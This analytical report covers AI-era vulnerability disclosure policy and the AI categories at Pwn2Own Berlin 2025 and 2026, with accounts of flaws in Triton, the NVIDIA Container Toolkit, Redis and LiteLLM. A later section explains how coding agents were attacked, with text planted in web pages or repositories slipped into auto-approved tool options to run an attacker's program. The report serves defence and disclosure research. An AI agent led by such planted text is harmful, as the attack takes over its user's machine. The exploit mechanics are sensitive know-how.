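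Helping with the work lowers C(t) directly, whereas shortening the deadline on each of fifty reports does not give a volunteer more hours. Trail of Bits and Anthropic both offer some help. Trail of Bits submitted 64 proposed code changes in its first week. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company includes a candidate patch where it can and tries to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports. The new deadlines also do not apply to AI findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from the company's free scanning service for maintainers.

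Much AI software comes from companies, and their frequent releases weaken the case for a long deadline. Project Zero introduced its grace period after cases such as a monthly update that was due two days after the deadline. A project that releases weekly rarely has that problem, because it can deliver a fix within days of writing it. Most of the remaining delay falls between two of CERT/CC's six events, when the fix is ready and when users deploy it. That gap is long for many users, and a deadline for the vendor does little to shorten it.

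In open-source projects, the fix may also reveal the flaw, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. Project Zero has long treated a public source-code patch as roughly equivalent to disclosure, even when it isn't labelled as a security fix. This matters more when one project builds on another. LM Studio, for instance, runs many models with code from llama.cpp, so an attacker could learn of a flaw from a fix in llama.cpp before LM Studio's users have an update to install.

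Silvanovich and Anthropic disagree about whether to withhold a vulnerability's details after a patch. Silvanovich argues that AI can turn a patch into an attack so quickly that defenders should assume no delay, and that withholding the details creates a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic will still wait 30 days before publishing them, to give users time to update. Both may be right about different attackers. A skilled group will not need the details, but a less capable one might. The wait also deprives careful defenders of information they could use to detect attacks or check that the patch works. For an open-source tool whose fix is a few changed lines, Silvanovich has the stronger argument, because those lines reveal most of the details.

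### Objections to fixed deadlines

Critics most often object that publishing an unfixed flaw gives it to criminals. Project Zero replies that it rarely publishes flaws without a patch. By July 2025, it had done so for 95 of 2,131 flaws, or 4.5%. It adds that its reports normally describe only one of the flaws needed for an attack, so an attacker still has much work to do, and anyone capable of that work could find another way in. This is a good answer for phones and browsers, which have several layers of protection, but it is weaker for AI servers, where one flaw can be enough, as it was in Triton. Project Zero also says that opportunistic attackers wait for flaws that need little further work, and Silvanovich now says that AI has sped up that work.

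Vendors also complained to Project Zero that its deadlines might lead them to fix its reports ahead of more serious ones, and the team had already accepted that some vendors did this. It hopes that if every researcher sets a deadline, vendors will go back to ranking flaws by their impact and will hire enough people to fix them all. A large company can hire that many people, but a volunteer project cannot, and it would miss more deadlines if every researcher set one. Some vendors warned that companies facing an impossible deadline might stop trying to meet it.

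Fixed limits also ignore differences between flaws. Anthropic allows more time for less serious ones, but Silvanovich rejects this, arguing that severity doesn't affect whether attackers will find a flaw. She is right about that, but the expected loss is the chance of discovery multiplied by the damage, so there is less reason to rush a patch for a flaw that does little damage. Her stronger argument is that Project Zero no longer has time to negotiate over each flaw, because it now finds several a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

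Some flaws take a long time to fix, however hard the vendor works. Project Zero allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, which were flaws in the design of processors, and it will still make rare exceptions of that kind. CERT/CC and Anthropic also make exceptions when a fix requires a change to a technical standard. CERT/CC has argued that large organisations already find a 45-day deadline hard to meet and that a shorter one would not realistically help.

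Whether that still holds depends largely on how often two people find the same flaw. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no rate. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes one case from October 2026, in which two security companies, Calif and Wiz, independently found the same critical flaw in the programming language PHP. Calif was using an OpenAI model. The collisions over Claude Code at Pwn2Own are further examples. Contestants all attack the same few products in the same weeks, so the contest overstates the risk of rediscovery for an ordinary flaw. However, popular AI tools attract much the same attention all year.

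In the PHP case, the defenders used the time before publication to write a patch and to prepare protections for websites. OpenAI worked on the protections with partners including Wiz and the network company Cloudflare. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*, OpenAI has since based a five-stage plan on the experience, in which the maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. Project Zero is wary of sharing reports early because it has seen leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. CERT/CC, by contrast, routinely gives advance details to trusted experts, vendors and operators of critical infrastructure. Advance sharing helps users most when a large provider can filter attacks for them, and it does very little for someone who runs a model server on a rented machine and learns of the flaw when everyone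 else does.

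## Pwn2Own Berlin 2025 and the first AI category

Pwn2Own first included AI software at its Berlin contest, held from 15 to 17 May 2025. That February, Childs (2025) had offered prizes for six targets in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin and Introducing an AI Category* and wondered whether the category would go "uncontested". Teams took control of the target in eight of ten attempts. In four of the eight, NVIDIA already knew about the flaw and had not patched it. Public records are detailed enough to trace two of the new flaws, in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit and the database Redis, from the contest to the patch and beyond. NVIDIA announced its fix after 59 days and Redis after 140.

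### Ten attempts on four products

The six targets were Chroma, pgvector, Ollama, Triton, the Container Toolkit and Redis, a general-purpose database that can also search vectors. Nobody attempted Ollama or pgvector. The table follows the running order and gives the results that Childs (2025) posted each day in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*.

| Date | Team | Target | Result | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
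| 15 May | Summoning Team (Sina Kheirkhah) | Triton | Collision | $15,000 |
| 15 May | Summoning Team (Sina Kheirkhah) | Chroma | Win | $20,000 |
| 15 May | Wiz | Triton | Failure | None |
| 15 May | Viettel Cyber Security | Triton | Collision | $15,000 |
| 16 May | FuzzingLabs | Triton | Collision | $15,000 |
| 16 May | Wiz | Redis | Win | $40,000 |
| 16 May | Qrious Secure | Triton | Win, with four bugs | $30,000 |
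| 17 May | Wiz | Container Toolkit | Win | $30,000 |
| 17 May | FPT NightWolf | Triton | Collision | $15,000 |
| 17 May | STAR Labs | Triton | Failure | None |

The AI prizes add up to $180,000, or 17% of the $1,078,750 that ZDI paid for the whole contest. Kovacs (2025), in *Hackers Earn Over $1 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*, gave $140,000, apparently because he left out the $40,000 for Redis, which he listed with prizes from other categories. Trend Micro's *Pwn2Own Berlin* has the same $180,000 but refers to twelve attempts, nine of them on Triton. Childs (2025), in *Pwn2Own Berlin*, scheduled ten, seven of them on Triton, and Ventuzelo and Benazzouz later counted the same ten. These two lists name every team, so they are more reliable than Trend Micro's summary.

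ZDI counted 28 zero-days in the contest sense, seven of them in the AI category. Childs did not say which seven, but the numbers fit if the wins over Chroma, Redis and the Container Toolkit took one bug each and all four of Qrious Secure's bugs were new. More than half of the AI total would then come from a single entry. (Trend Micro says that only one Triton bug was new to NVIDIA, perhaps counting the chain as one.)

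The Chroma flaw has no public history. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz found no technical details of it when they reviewed the results for a later conference talk, so they could say only that the exploit had met the contest's standard.

### Why seven entries went to Triton

Prize money does not explain Triton's popularity. The prize for Triton was $30,000, the same as for the Container Toolkit and $10,000 less than for Redis, and those two products drew only one team each. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz's account of how FuzzingLabs chose its targets is more helpful. The team compared the six products on how complex the code was, how much of it an outsider could reach, how easily the team could run it on its own machines, how mature and well tested it was, and how much damage a successful attack could do.

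Ollama and Triton were the most promising targets for FuzzingLabs. It already knew Ollama well, having found seven vulnerabilities in it between October 2024 and February 2025, and could run and test it with little effort. Triton's code was new and changing fast. It takes in network requests, model files and complicated configuration files, and an attacker may be able to tamper with any of them. Triton also has several components called backends, each of which runs models built with a different framework, and FuzzingLabs found that they checked their inputs inconsistently. Redis would look much less promising by these standards, since it is old and many people have used and studied its code.

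After the rewrite of Ollama broke its exploit, FuzzingLabs had only Triton left to target. It had found several bugs there, including one that leaked memory addresses and others that crashed the server. It took the unchecked model name to Berlin, a bug that gave it control of the server in one reliable step. Such an exploit suits a contest with three short attempts. But a vendor's own engineers are also likely to notice such a simple flaw, and NVIDIA's engineers had already found this one.

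### NVIDIA's backlog

According to Ventuzelo and Benazzouz, NVIDIA assigned four engineers to audit Triton and the Container Toolkit before the contest, and they recorded more than 20 bugs in a private tracker. Trend Micro confirms that a review before the contest had found many of the flaws that contestants went on to use. NVIDIA had 80 days between the announcement of the AI category and the first attempt, and did not manage to fix every flaw it found in that time.

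The collisions are therefore good evidence that the audit worked and that patching lagged behind it. They also made the results look better for NVIDIA than they were for its users, since four outside teams had working exploits for flaws that the company knew about but had not yet patched.

NVIDIA's bulletin of 4 August 2025 covered 17 Triton vulnerabilities. According to the version numbers in AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory*, NVIDIA had fixed them over three monthly releases, with six in version 25.05, two in 25.06 and nine in 25.07. A second bulletin, which Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2025) dates to 16 September, added five more.

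This arrangement helped users who install every release. In eight of the 17 cases, they had the fix in place (D, in CERT/CC's terms) before the public knew about the flaw (P). But users who update only after a security notice had no particular reason to install 25.05 or 25.06, and stayed vulnerable until at least August. Meanwhile, the public code changes could have shown attackers where to look.

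The model-name flaw took even longer. NVIDIA fixed it in version 25.08, according to AhnLab, and announced it on 16 September, 123 days after FuzzingLabs had demonstrated it. NVIDIA published fixes in 80 and 81 days for two sets of Triton flaws that outsiders reported to it in the same week of May. It may have fixed those sooner because an outsider's report comes with a deadline and somebody waiting to publish, unlike a bug in a private tracker. Some vendors have complained to Project Zero that deadlines change the order in which they fix things, which would fit this explanation. One slow patch is weak evidence, though, and the flaw may simply have been hard to repair.

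Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-38129 · Nvidia · Nvidia Triton Inference Server* (2025) estimated that more than 2,800 devices were potentially affected. In the CVE record, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, CISA recorded no exploitation but judged that attackers could automate an attack.

The target list also attracted people who did not compete. A new employee at Trail of Bits needed a project for practising with automated code scanners and picked Triton because it was in the contest. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) describes the two vulnerabilities the employee found, which let an attacker crash the server with a request of about 3 MB. Triton allocated memory according to how many pieces a request arrived in, without limiting the number. At least one flaw had been in the code for more than five years, and most of the affected endpoints require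 no login by default.

The engineer tried for some time to turn the crash into remote code execution but failed. Both flaws still got a severity score of 9.8, the same as the model-name flaw, which gave FuzzingLabs full control of the server. The scores therefore would not have helped an operator decide which of these flaws to patch first.

NVIDIA has continued to fix flaws in Triton. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server EVBufferToJson Uncaught Exception Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) describes another way to crash the server, which ZDI reported in September 2025 and published 138 days later. AhnLab listed a further security update for Triton in August 2026.

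### Two attacks that used the same leak

Wiz's attempt to hack Triton failed on the first day of the contest. On 4 August, the day of NVIDIA's bulletin, Wiz published three Triton vulnerabilities that an attacker with no login could combine to take over a server. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* traces them to the backend that runs models written in Python. This backend splits its work between two processes, which exchange data through an area of shared memory. The area has a long, unique name that outsiders are not supposed to know.

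An unusually large request made Triton return an error message that included the name of its backend's private shared memory area. Triton lets clients name a shared memory area of their own for it to read inputs from and write results to, but it did not check whether the named area belonged to the client or to Triton itself. An attacker who supplied the leaked name could therefore read and change the backend's private data with ordinary requests. Wiz described in general terms how corrupting that data could lead to remote code execution, but withheld the details.

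An overly informative error message leaked the name that the rest of the attack depended on. A company sorting a long list of bugs by severity might well put such a leak near the bottom, because it looks trivial on its own.

Wiz does not say whether it tried this attack on stage, but it probably did. Childs's schedule lists Ronen Shustin and Nir Ohfeld for the attempt on 15 May. Both belong to the team that published the chain, and Wiz reported it to NVIDIA on the day of the attempt. If the attacks were the same, the attempt failed even though the chain was a real way into the server, and NVIDIA learned of it only because Wiz reported it anyway.

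Qrious Secure's winning chain, shown a day later, included the same leak. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server SharedMemoryManager Error Message Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) credits the team's two contestants. Vulners links the flaw to CVE-2025-23320, one of Wiz's three identifiers. Zero Day Initiative says another bug in the chain let the contestants write past the end of a block of memory.

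NVIDIA acknowledged Wiz's report on 16 May, the day Qrious Secure demonstrated its exploit chain, so NVIDIA may already have had a description of the leak when the demonstration began. ZDI still accepted the chain as new and paid the full $30,000. ZDI may have considered only what NVIDIA knew before the contest, or nobody may have compared the two reports in time.

### How a container could take over its host

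Wiz won on the last day by exploiting CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the Container Toolkit. A privileged program on the host accepted settings from an untrusted container. The flaw did not involve memory corruption.

A container starts from an image, a file that holds its programs and data. Whoever builds the image can also set environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. Inside the container, these variables are harmless because they affect only the container's own programs. But the toolkit's hooks run outside the container, with administrator rights on the host.

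The industry standard for containers provides for several kinds of hook. Some run in a clean environment, but Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the kind NVIDIA used for this step inherits the image's environment variables unless the developer prevents it, which NVIDIA had not done. On Linux, some environment variables change which code a program loads as it starts, and this hook ran where it could load files from the container. An attacker could therefore build an image containing a file of code and a variable that made the hook load it. The code then ran on the host with the hook's privileges. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) attributes the flaw to missing restrictions on the variables passed to the hook.

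Each part behaved as documented, so the attack didn't need the delicate memory manipulation that makes many exploits unreliable. Wiz's version was three lines long. This was the second serious container escape the company had found in the toolkit in about a year, after CVE-2024-0132. Wiz argues that operators should never rely on containers alone to keep customers apart, and should add a stronger barrier such as a virtual machine.

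Outside a shared cloud, an attacker exploiting this flaw needs someone to run a malicious image. The attacker might deceive a developer or tamper with a collection of images that a company trusts. Internet exposure therefore does not show which machines to patch first, and Wiz told operators to start with the hosts that run public or untrusted images. Operators who could not update to version 1.17.8 could switch off the hook.

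Çıtak (2025), in *A critical flaw in NVIDIA's toolkit allows AI container escapes*, reported Wiz's estimate that about 37% of cloud environments were susceptible. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz make the weaker claim that the same share have the toolkit. Both figures are shares of environments, not machines, and do not show how many of those environments run containers supplied by strangers.

NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July, 59 days after the contest. Two days later, Wiz published an explanation with the complete exploit. GCVE links to analyses that others have written since. Neither Wiz nor ZDI reported any attacks when they published in July. Honeypots would probably not detect such attacks, because most wait for connections from the internet and this attack takes place inside a machine that already runs the attacker's container. A cloud company might see an attack in its own logs, but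 it would have little reason to tell anyone.

### A thirteen-year-old flaw in Redis

Redis is a database that keeps data in memory for fast access. Users can send it short scripts written in Lua, which it runs in a sandbox so that they can work with the database but not with the rest of the machine. CVE-2025-49844, which Wiz named RediShell, let a script escape the sandbox and run code on the host.

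The flaw is a use-after-free, in which a program releases a piece of memory but keeps its address and later uses that address as if the old data were still there. By then, the memory may hold something else. If an attacker can choose what it holds, the program will treat the attacker's data as its own, and some of that data may determine which code the program runs next.

Lua frees memory automatically with a garbage collector, which finds data no longer in use. According to Redis's advisory, which Openwall (2025) reproduces, a specially written script could manipulate the garbage collector and trigger the flaw. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Redis Lua Use-After-Free Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) adds that the Lua interpreter did not check that an object still existed before working on it.

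This mistake had been in Redis for about 13 years and affected every version with Lua scripting. Years of use and study had made Redis look like a poor prospect, but they had not revealed the flaw. Wiz's *RediShell* reports that the flaw also affected Valkey, a separate project built from Redis's code, and the Redis services that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run for customers. The flaw was unrelated to AI or vector search. ZDI made Redis an AI target because AI applications use it, and the $40,000 prize paid for the discovery of an old flaw in general infrastructure.

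Redis says in its advisory that the attacker must be an authenticated user, while ZDI says in its own that no authentication is necessary. They differ because the official Redis container image does not require a password by default, so on many servers anyone can connect and exploit the flaw. Wiz found about 330,000 Redis servers on the internet, of which about 60,000 had no login. To exploit the rest, an attacker would have to obtain or guess a password. These figures exclude servers on internal networks, which Wiz warns are often set up without a login. Wiz estimates that 75% of cloud environments use Redis.

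Redis and Valkey both released patches on 3 October 2025. Wiz and ZDI published their accounts three days later. Wiz left out the information needed for an exploit so that users had time to update, but Vulners lists a public exploit from 7 October. The exploit's author may have worked from the patch, in which case Wiz's omission made little difference.

Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-49844* now lists 26 public exploits, but the number is misleading. The site labels six of them as scanners or detection tools and one as containing no exploit. Of the 19 it marks as working, one attacks an unrelated web application, and several others look like copies of the same program.

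Attackers probably exploited the Redis flaw before the end of 2025, but the date of the first attack is uncertain. GCVE's *Redis Lua Use-After-Free may lead to remote code execution* (2025) includes an entry from the tracking service KEVIntel, which recorded successful exploitation on 15 October with 70% confidence. Exploit Intel reports that VulnCheck added the flaw to its KEV list on 23 December, and marks its use in ransomware attacks as confirmed. Both dates show when a service listed the flaw, and the attacks may have begun earlier. In March 2026 CISA still recorded only a proof of concept, but it can be slow to record attacks, as it was with Langflow.

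### From the stage to the first attacks

| Flaw | Vendor aware | Patch announced | Days | Public exploit | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266 | 17 May | 15 July | 59 | 17 July | None reported at publication |
| Triton, Qrious Secure's chain | 16 May | 4 August | 80 | None from ZDI | None reported at publication |
| Triton, Wiz's chain | 15 May | 4 August | 81 | Wiz withheld it | None reported at publication |
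| Triton model name, CVE-2025-23316 | Before 16 May | 16 September | 123 after the demonstration | Method described in a later talk | None recorded in September |
| Redis, CVE-2025-49844 | 16 May | 3 October | 140 | 7 October | Listed from 15 October, with 70% confidence |

In all five cases, the vendor knew about the flaw (V) and had a fix ready (F) before the details became public (P), and nobody has reported earlier attacks (A). The vendors and researchers therefore got the first part of CERT/CC's preferred order right. The rest depended on when the operator installed the fix (D). For a Redis server updated on 5 October, the order was V-F-P-D-X-A, which meets eleven of the twelve preferences. An update on 10 October, after the first public exploit (X), meets ten. If KEVIntel's date for the first attack is right, an update on 20 October meets only nine.

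Operators of the Container Toolkit had to update within two days to have the fix in place before the exploit became public. An ordinary operator could again meet at most eleven of the twelve preferences, although toolkit users had waited 59 days for a fix and Redis users had waited 140. Companies that run Redis as a service could have met all twelve by installing the fix before 3 October.

The intervals also depend on the date they are counted from. According to its advisories, ZDI reported the Redis and Container Toolkit bugs to the vendors on 5 June, which would shorten the waits to 120 and 40 days respectively. The date given for one of Qrious Secure's Triton bugs is 8 July, more than seven weeks after the team's win. These are probably the dates of formal reports, because Childs wrote on the last day of the contest that ZDI had already disclosed all 28 zero-days to the vendors, and Wiz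 dates its own reports to the day of each demonstration.

By either count, Redis took longer than the 90 days that ZDI allows after Pwn2Own, and ZDI waited for a patch before publishing. The flaw's CVE identifier dates from 11 June, so Redis had not overlooked the report. It may have spent part of the next 114 days coordinating with Valkey and the cloud companies, whose customers would have been exposed if Redis had released its fix alone.

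ZDI's decision to wait looks reasonable, though there was a case for telling users sooner. Redis owners could have protected themselves without a patch by blocking Lua scripts through the database's access controls, and an early warning would have let the owners of those 60,000 open servers do so in the summer. But many applications depend on the scripts, so some owners could not have followed the advice, and the warning would have alerted every attacker to the Lua interpreter. Owners who ignored it would have been worse off, and there were probably many of them, since all 60,000 had already left a database on the internet without a password.

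ZDI had already revealed a little in the contest results, where Childs announced on the day that Wiz had exploited a use-after-free in Redis, 140 days before users could install a fix. This gave attackers little help, because Redis is a large program and the flaw had gone unnoticed for 13 years. His description of the Container Toolkit bug was more useful to them. He classed it as "External Initialization of Trusted Variables", which comes close to naming the cause, and the toolkit is a much smaller program to search. The contest results would have been safer if, like Project Zero's early notices, they had left out the type of flaw.

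## Pwn2Own in 2026, with coding agents as targets and more entries than places

At Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2026, contestants made 26 attempts on AI software, up from ten the year before, and took control of the target in 23 of them. Coding agents were targets for the first time, and contestants hacked all three on the list (Claude Code, Codex and Cursor). So many people wanted to compete that ZDI turned away researchers who had working exploits. One of them reported a Firefox flaw to Mozilla, and the patch broke the exploits of contestants who had places. ZDI then tightened its entry rules for the October contest in Ireland, where a team hacked Codex again.

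### Twenty-six attempts in Berlin

The table counts the AI attempts in Childs's daily results. An entry is "new" if every bug in it was new, "partly new" if one of them was already known, and "known" if ZDI ruled the whole entry a collision.

| Target | Attempts | New | Partly new | Known | Failed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | $90,000 |
| Claude Code and Claude Desktop | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | $70,000 |
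| Megatron Bridge | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | $42,500 |
| Container Toolkit | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | $75,000 |
| LiteLLM | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | $65,750 |
| LM Studio | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $60,000 |
| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $45,000 |
| Ollama | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $28,000 |
| Chroma | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $20,000 |
| Oracle Autonomous AI Database | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | $0 |
| **Total** | **26** | **14** | **2** | **7** | **3** | **$496,250** |

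AI software was the target of 59% of the 44 attempts at the contest, but those attempts earned only 38% of the $1,298,250 in prizes. Attempts on AI software earned about $19,100 on average, compared with about $44,600 for attempts on other software, such as Windows or Microsoft Exchange. They also succeeded more often, 88% of the time compared with 72% for the rest. AI products may therefore have been easier to break, but the sample is small and ZDI had already chosen which entries to admit.

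All four attempts on Anthropic's products worked on stage, and all four were collisions. Several press reports got this or similar results wrong. securitypointbreak counted only three Claude collisions and took them as a sign that Anthropic's staff were finding bugs before outsiders did. It left out the best evidence for this claim, Viettel's entry on the first day. That is the only one of the four where Childs wrote that the vendor already knew of the bug. Childs described the Claude Desktop bug only as "previously known". On the last day, according to Childs, Compass Security's entry matched an earlier attempt and Out Of Bounds used an already disclosed bug.

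Anthropic had therefore found or been told about at least one of the bugs and had not yet fixed it. The four entries may have involved only one or two distinct bugs. Even so, four teams could each have taken over a Claude Code user's machine on the day of the contest. Users of NVIDIA's Triton were in the same position the year before.

*Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, Day One*, from Security Affairs (2026), reported that Doyensec won $40,000 for an attack on Codex, but Childs recorded the attack as a collision worth $10,000. Even Trend Micro, which runs the contest, listed Oracle's database among the successfully attacked products, although the only attempt on it had failed. Mistakes like these make the number of new flaws look larger than it was.

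### Why the coding agents fell in similar ways

In a coding agent, a model proposes an action, such as searching a folder or running a test, and an ordinary program around the model decides whether to carry out the action at once, ask the user or refuse. The actions mostly use tools that developers have had for decades. A Trend Micro researcher who experimented with such agents was surprised at how much they relied on *grep* and *find*, two commands that search text and files, and on short Python programs.

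Trend Micro considered these tools too powerful to give an agent, because some of them have gained new capabilities over the years. An agent that asked permission for every search would be useless, so its maker lets it run some commands without asking. But many developer tools can also start other programs when given the right option, and a rule that approves a tool by name may approve all of its options too. If an attacker can get text from a web page or a code repository into those options, a harmless search can end up running the attacker's program.

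Programmers call this argument injection. Ikotas Labs, a Japanese security company, used a single bug of this kind to break Codex in October, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One*. The bug that Compass Security used against Codex in May was closely related. Childs classed it as CWE-150, the catalogue number for failing to neutralise special characters that another program will treat as instructions.

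Trend Micro also criticized the way agents ask for approval. When a developer downloads an unfamiliar project and asks an agent to explain it, the agent asks whether the developer trusts the files. The developer wanted help because they had not read the files, so any answer is a guess. Someone who has already approved thirty harmless commands that morning will probably approve the next one too.

An approval prompt therefore makes the user responsible for a decision without giving them the information needed to make it. ZDI seems to accept that this can be a security flaw. Its October rules excluded deceptive screens from the coding-agent category only if they were "unrelated to permission prompts", so a contestant who tricked the user through the prompt itself could still have a valid entry.

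Patching one bug at a time may not help for long. Trend Micro wrote that the bugs in Codex were similar and that the general idea behind them was already known, yet most counted as new. OpenAI's 90 days to fix the May flaws ended in mid-August, and Ikotas Labs hacked Codex again on 6 October. Either OpenAI's repairs left similar bugs in place or newer code introduced one.

In its main report on the contest, Trend Micro went too far by extending the diagnosis to every AI product that contestants broke, writing that each had trusted whatever arrived through some outside tool or protocol. According to Childs, Out Of Bounds broke Chroma with an integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space that holds it, and a race condition, in which two operations interfere because of their timing. The second team to break the Container Toolkit exploited a use-after-free, the same type of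 memory error as in Redis. These are old kinds of mistake that occur in all sorts of software. Trend Micro's staff could not attend every session, and their examples cover only Codex, LiteLLM, LM Studio and Megatron Bridge.

Defenders have few ways to protect a coding agent before a patch arrives. By 19 May, Trend Micro had given its customers nine network filters against flaws from the contest. Four protected LiteLLM, but none protected a coding agent, because an attack hidden in a project's files may look like any other download. Trend Micro, which sells monitoring software, recommends monitoring the developer's machine instead for signs such as an agent unexpectedly starting a command shell. The advice is sensible, but coding agents normally run commands, so the software would have to pick out the few malicious ones among hundreds.

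### A LiteLLM exploit that never reached the stage

*How I Got the RCE and Lost the Slot* (flex0geek, 2026) is one of the most detailed public accounts of an attack prepared for Pwn2Own Berlin. It describes three vulnerabilities in LiteLLM that together gave an ordinary user of the gateway full control of the machine. The researcher, who writes under the name flex0geek, did not get to compete in Berlin.

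ZDI had said that contestants would receive an ordinary user's key, so the attack first had to gain more rights. LiteLLM let any user create a new key and choose which parts of the program it could reach, without checking that the user was entitled to that access. With the new key, the user could edit their own account to become an administrator. Administrators could test prompt templates, and LiteLLM processed those templates without a sandbox, so a malicious template could run commands on the machine. The exploit worked 120 times in a row and usually took less than a second.

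The researcher had a working version on 25 March and submitted it to ZDI on 1 April. On 20 April, someone else published the template flaw, now CVE-2026-42203. At about the same time, LiteLLM's developers fixed the other two flaws without public notice that flex0geek could find. Anyone still on an older version had no warning that an ordinary user could become an administrator.

The patch for the template flaw was also incomplete. It added a sandbox in only one of the four places where LiteLLM processed templates, and the other three were still open on 9 May. The researcher offered ZDI an attack through one of them as a replacement, but later added that another researcher had apparently found that bug too. Other people had therefore independently found both the original flaw and its replacement within a few weeks, a small example of the rediscovery that Project Zero and Anthropic cite to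 justify shorter deadlines.

The contest gave flex0geek a reason to keep the flaws from LiteLLM's developers. It opened in Berlin 50 days after the first working exploit, and the 90 days for a patch would have started only after that. A direct report in March could have brought users a fix much sooner, but flex0geek would have given up a chance at $40,000. Prizes draw researchers to software they might otherwise ignore, but they also delay fixes. The delay matters most in a product like LiteLLM, where other people are looking at the same code.

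flex0geek did not compete because a visa for Germany didn't arrive in time. The researcher had also entered an attack on NVIDIA's Dynamo but withdrew it on 2 May, after ZDI explained that it would not accept attacks through pickle files or *trust_remote_code*. Even with a visa, the LiteLLM exploit might have earned little, because by May the developers had fixed at least one of the three flaws it relied on, and probably all three.

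### More entries than places

ZDI closed registration for Berlin early because the contest was full, which had never happened in the contest's 19 years. Each attempt needs a place in the three-day schedule, a machine set up to match the entry and staff to check the result. Security Point Break (2026) reported in *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* that close to 100 entries arrived in the last 72 hours. Childs told the site that ZDI had expected the AI targets to be popular but had been "clearly incorrect about the rate of late entries".

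He attributed the rush to AI tools, which researchers were using to find bugs and to write the documents needed to register. According to the same report, submissions across ZDI's whole programme, not only the contest, had risen 450% in a year. Other programmes were also receiving far more reports, and Muncaster cites a Google count in which monthly vulnerability disclosures doubled between January and July 2026.

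Other widely repeated numbers have much weaker support. Security Point Break repeated a count of more than 150 rejected researchers from the website AwesomeAgents.ai, but said it had not verified the figure. The count is possible, because about 100 entries arrived in the last three days alone and one entry can come from a team of five. Some people had also been trying for longer. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days*, from Hackread (2026), describes a researcher known as RyotaK who tried for three weeks to register before learning that there was no room.

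Both outlets also reported that a group called xchglabs had 86 vulnerabilities ready. Their lists of the affected products differed, but both included PyTorch, a library for building models that was not among the contest's thirteen AI targets. The group may well have found 86 real flaws, but a working contest entry requires much more than a vulnerability, so ZDI didn't necessarily turn down 86 working exploits.

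Hackread described a wave of "revenge disclosure" by researchers giving away their secrets, but the named cases look more responsible. Hackread said xchglabs was sending its findings to the affected companies. ZDI urged researchers who didn't get a place in the contest to report to the vendor or through ZDI's ordinary bounty programme. Neither outlet identified an attack on users that began with a rejected entry.

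Although the schedule was full, Childs's daily posts list five entries whose teams withdrew after the contest had begun, and Trend Micro said there were more withdrawals than it had expected. ZDI had refused working exploits while holding places for teams that did not use them. A waiting list would have filled some of those places, but only with researchers who were already in Berlin or could get there within a day or two.

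### How a rejected entry removed accepted ones

A researcher known as ggwhyp had an exploit that used a web page opened in Firefox to take control of a Windows machine. ZDI rejected the entry for lack of room, so ggwhyp reported the flaws to Mozilla. Mozilla fixed them in Firefox 150.0.3, released the week of the contest. Contestants with places then had to attack the patched browser, and Childs confirmed that the fix "ended up knocking out other Firefox entries".

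He did not identify the entries. His results show that two contestants withdrew attacks on Firefox on the first day and a third failed on the second, so nobody hacked the browser in Berlin. A single update disabled more than one exploit, so the contestants had probably found some of the same bugs as ggwhyp.

Users were better off because Mozilla fixed the flaws before the contest had finished. Mozilla told Security Point Break that it knew of no attacks and that nobody had published the exploit code, although videos of the exploit were circulating. If ggwhyp had received a place, Mozilla would have learned of the flaws a few days later and would then have had up to 90 days to fix them. The contestants lost out, because they had spent weeks on exploits that they could no longer use.

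The case also shows how much the contest depends on researchers keeping quiet until their turn on stage. Only researchers with a place have a reason to wait, so the more people ZDI turns away, the more reports vendors receive just before the contest, and the more likely an accepted exploit is to fail. This is a problem for ZDI and its contestants, but mostly good for everybody else because the flaws get fixed sooner.

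### What contestants and ZDI did with AI

Trend Micro published two accounts of how the Berlin contestants used AI. According to one, every team questioned had used a language model at some stage, but according to the other, a few teams had worked entirely without AI. The accounts probably differ because Trend Micro's staff attended different sessions, but both describe AI use as normal among contestants.

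Nearly every team questioned for the first account used a model to write the white paper that ZDI requires. Teams that did not work in English found models useful for translation, although some translations contained odd words. Many teams used a coding agent to search for bugs. Some used AI mainly to develop the exploit once they had a bug, especially to hide the attack from security software on the target machine.

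flex0geek, the LiteLLM researcher, was not on any of these teams but describes a false alarm of the kind they all complained about. flex0geek had drafted an urgent report that LiteLLM did not properly sign its software releases, then quickly checked the project's documentation and found that it did. The researcher dropped the report and built an AI agent to challenge future drafts before sending them.

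False alarms are a manageable nuisance for someone preparing a contest exploit, who can test each suspected bug on a copy of the software and discard the ones that don't work. Trend Micro points out that hunting for bugs by hand also leads to many dead ends, and argues that AI's speed matters more than its accuracy. An agent can read a large program far faster than a person can, including one in a programming language the person barely knows. Maintainers who receive untested reports have to do the checking themselves.

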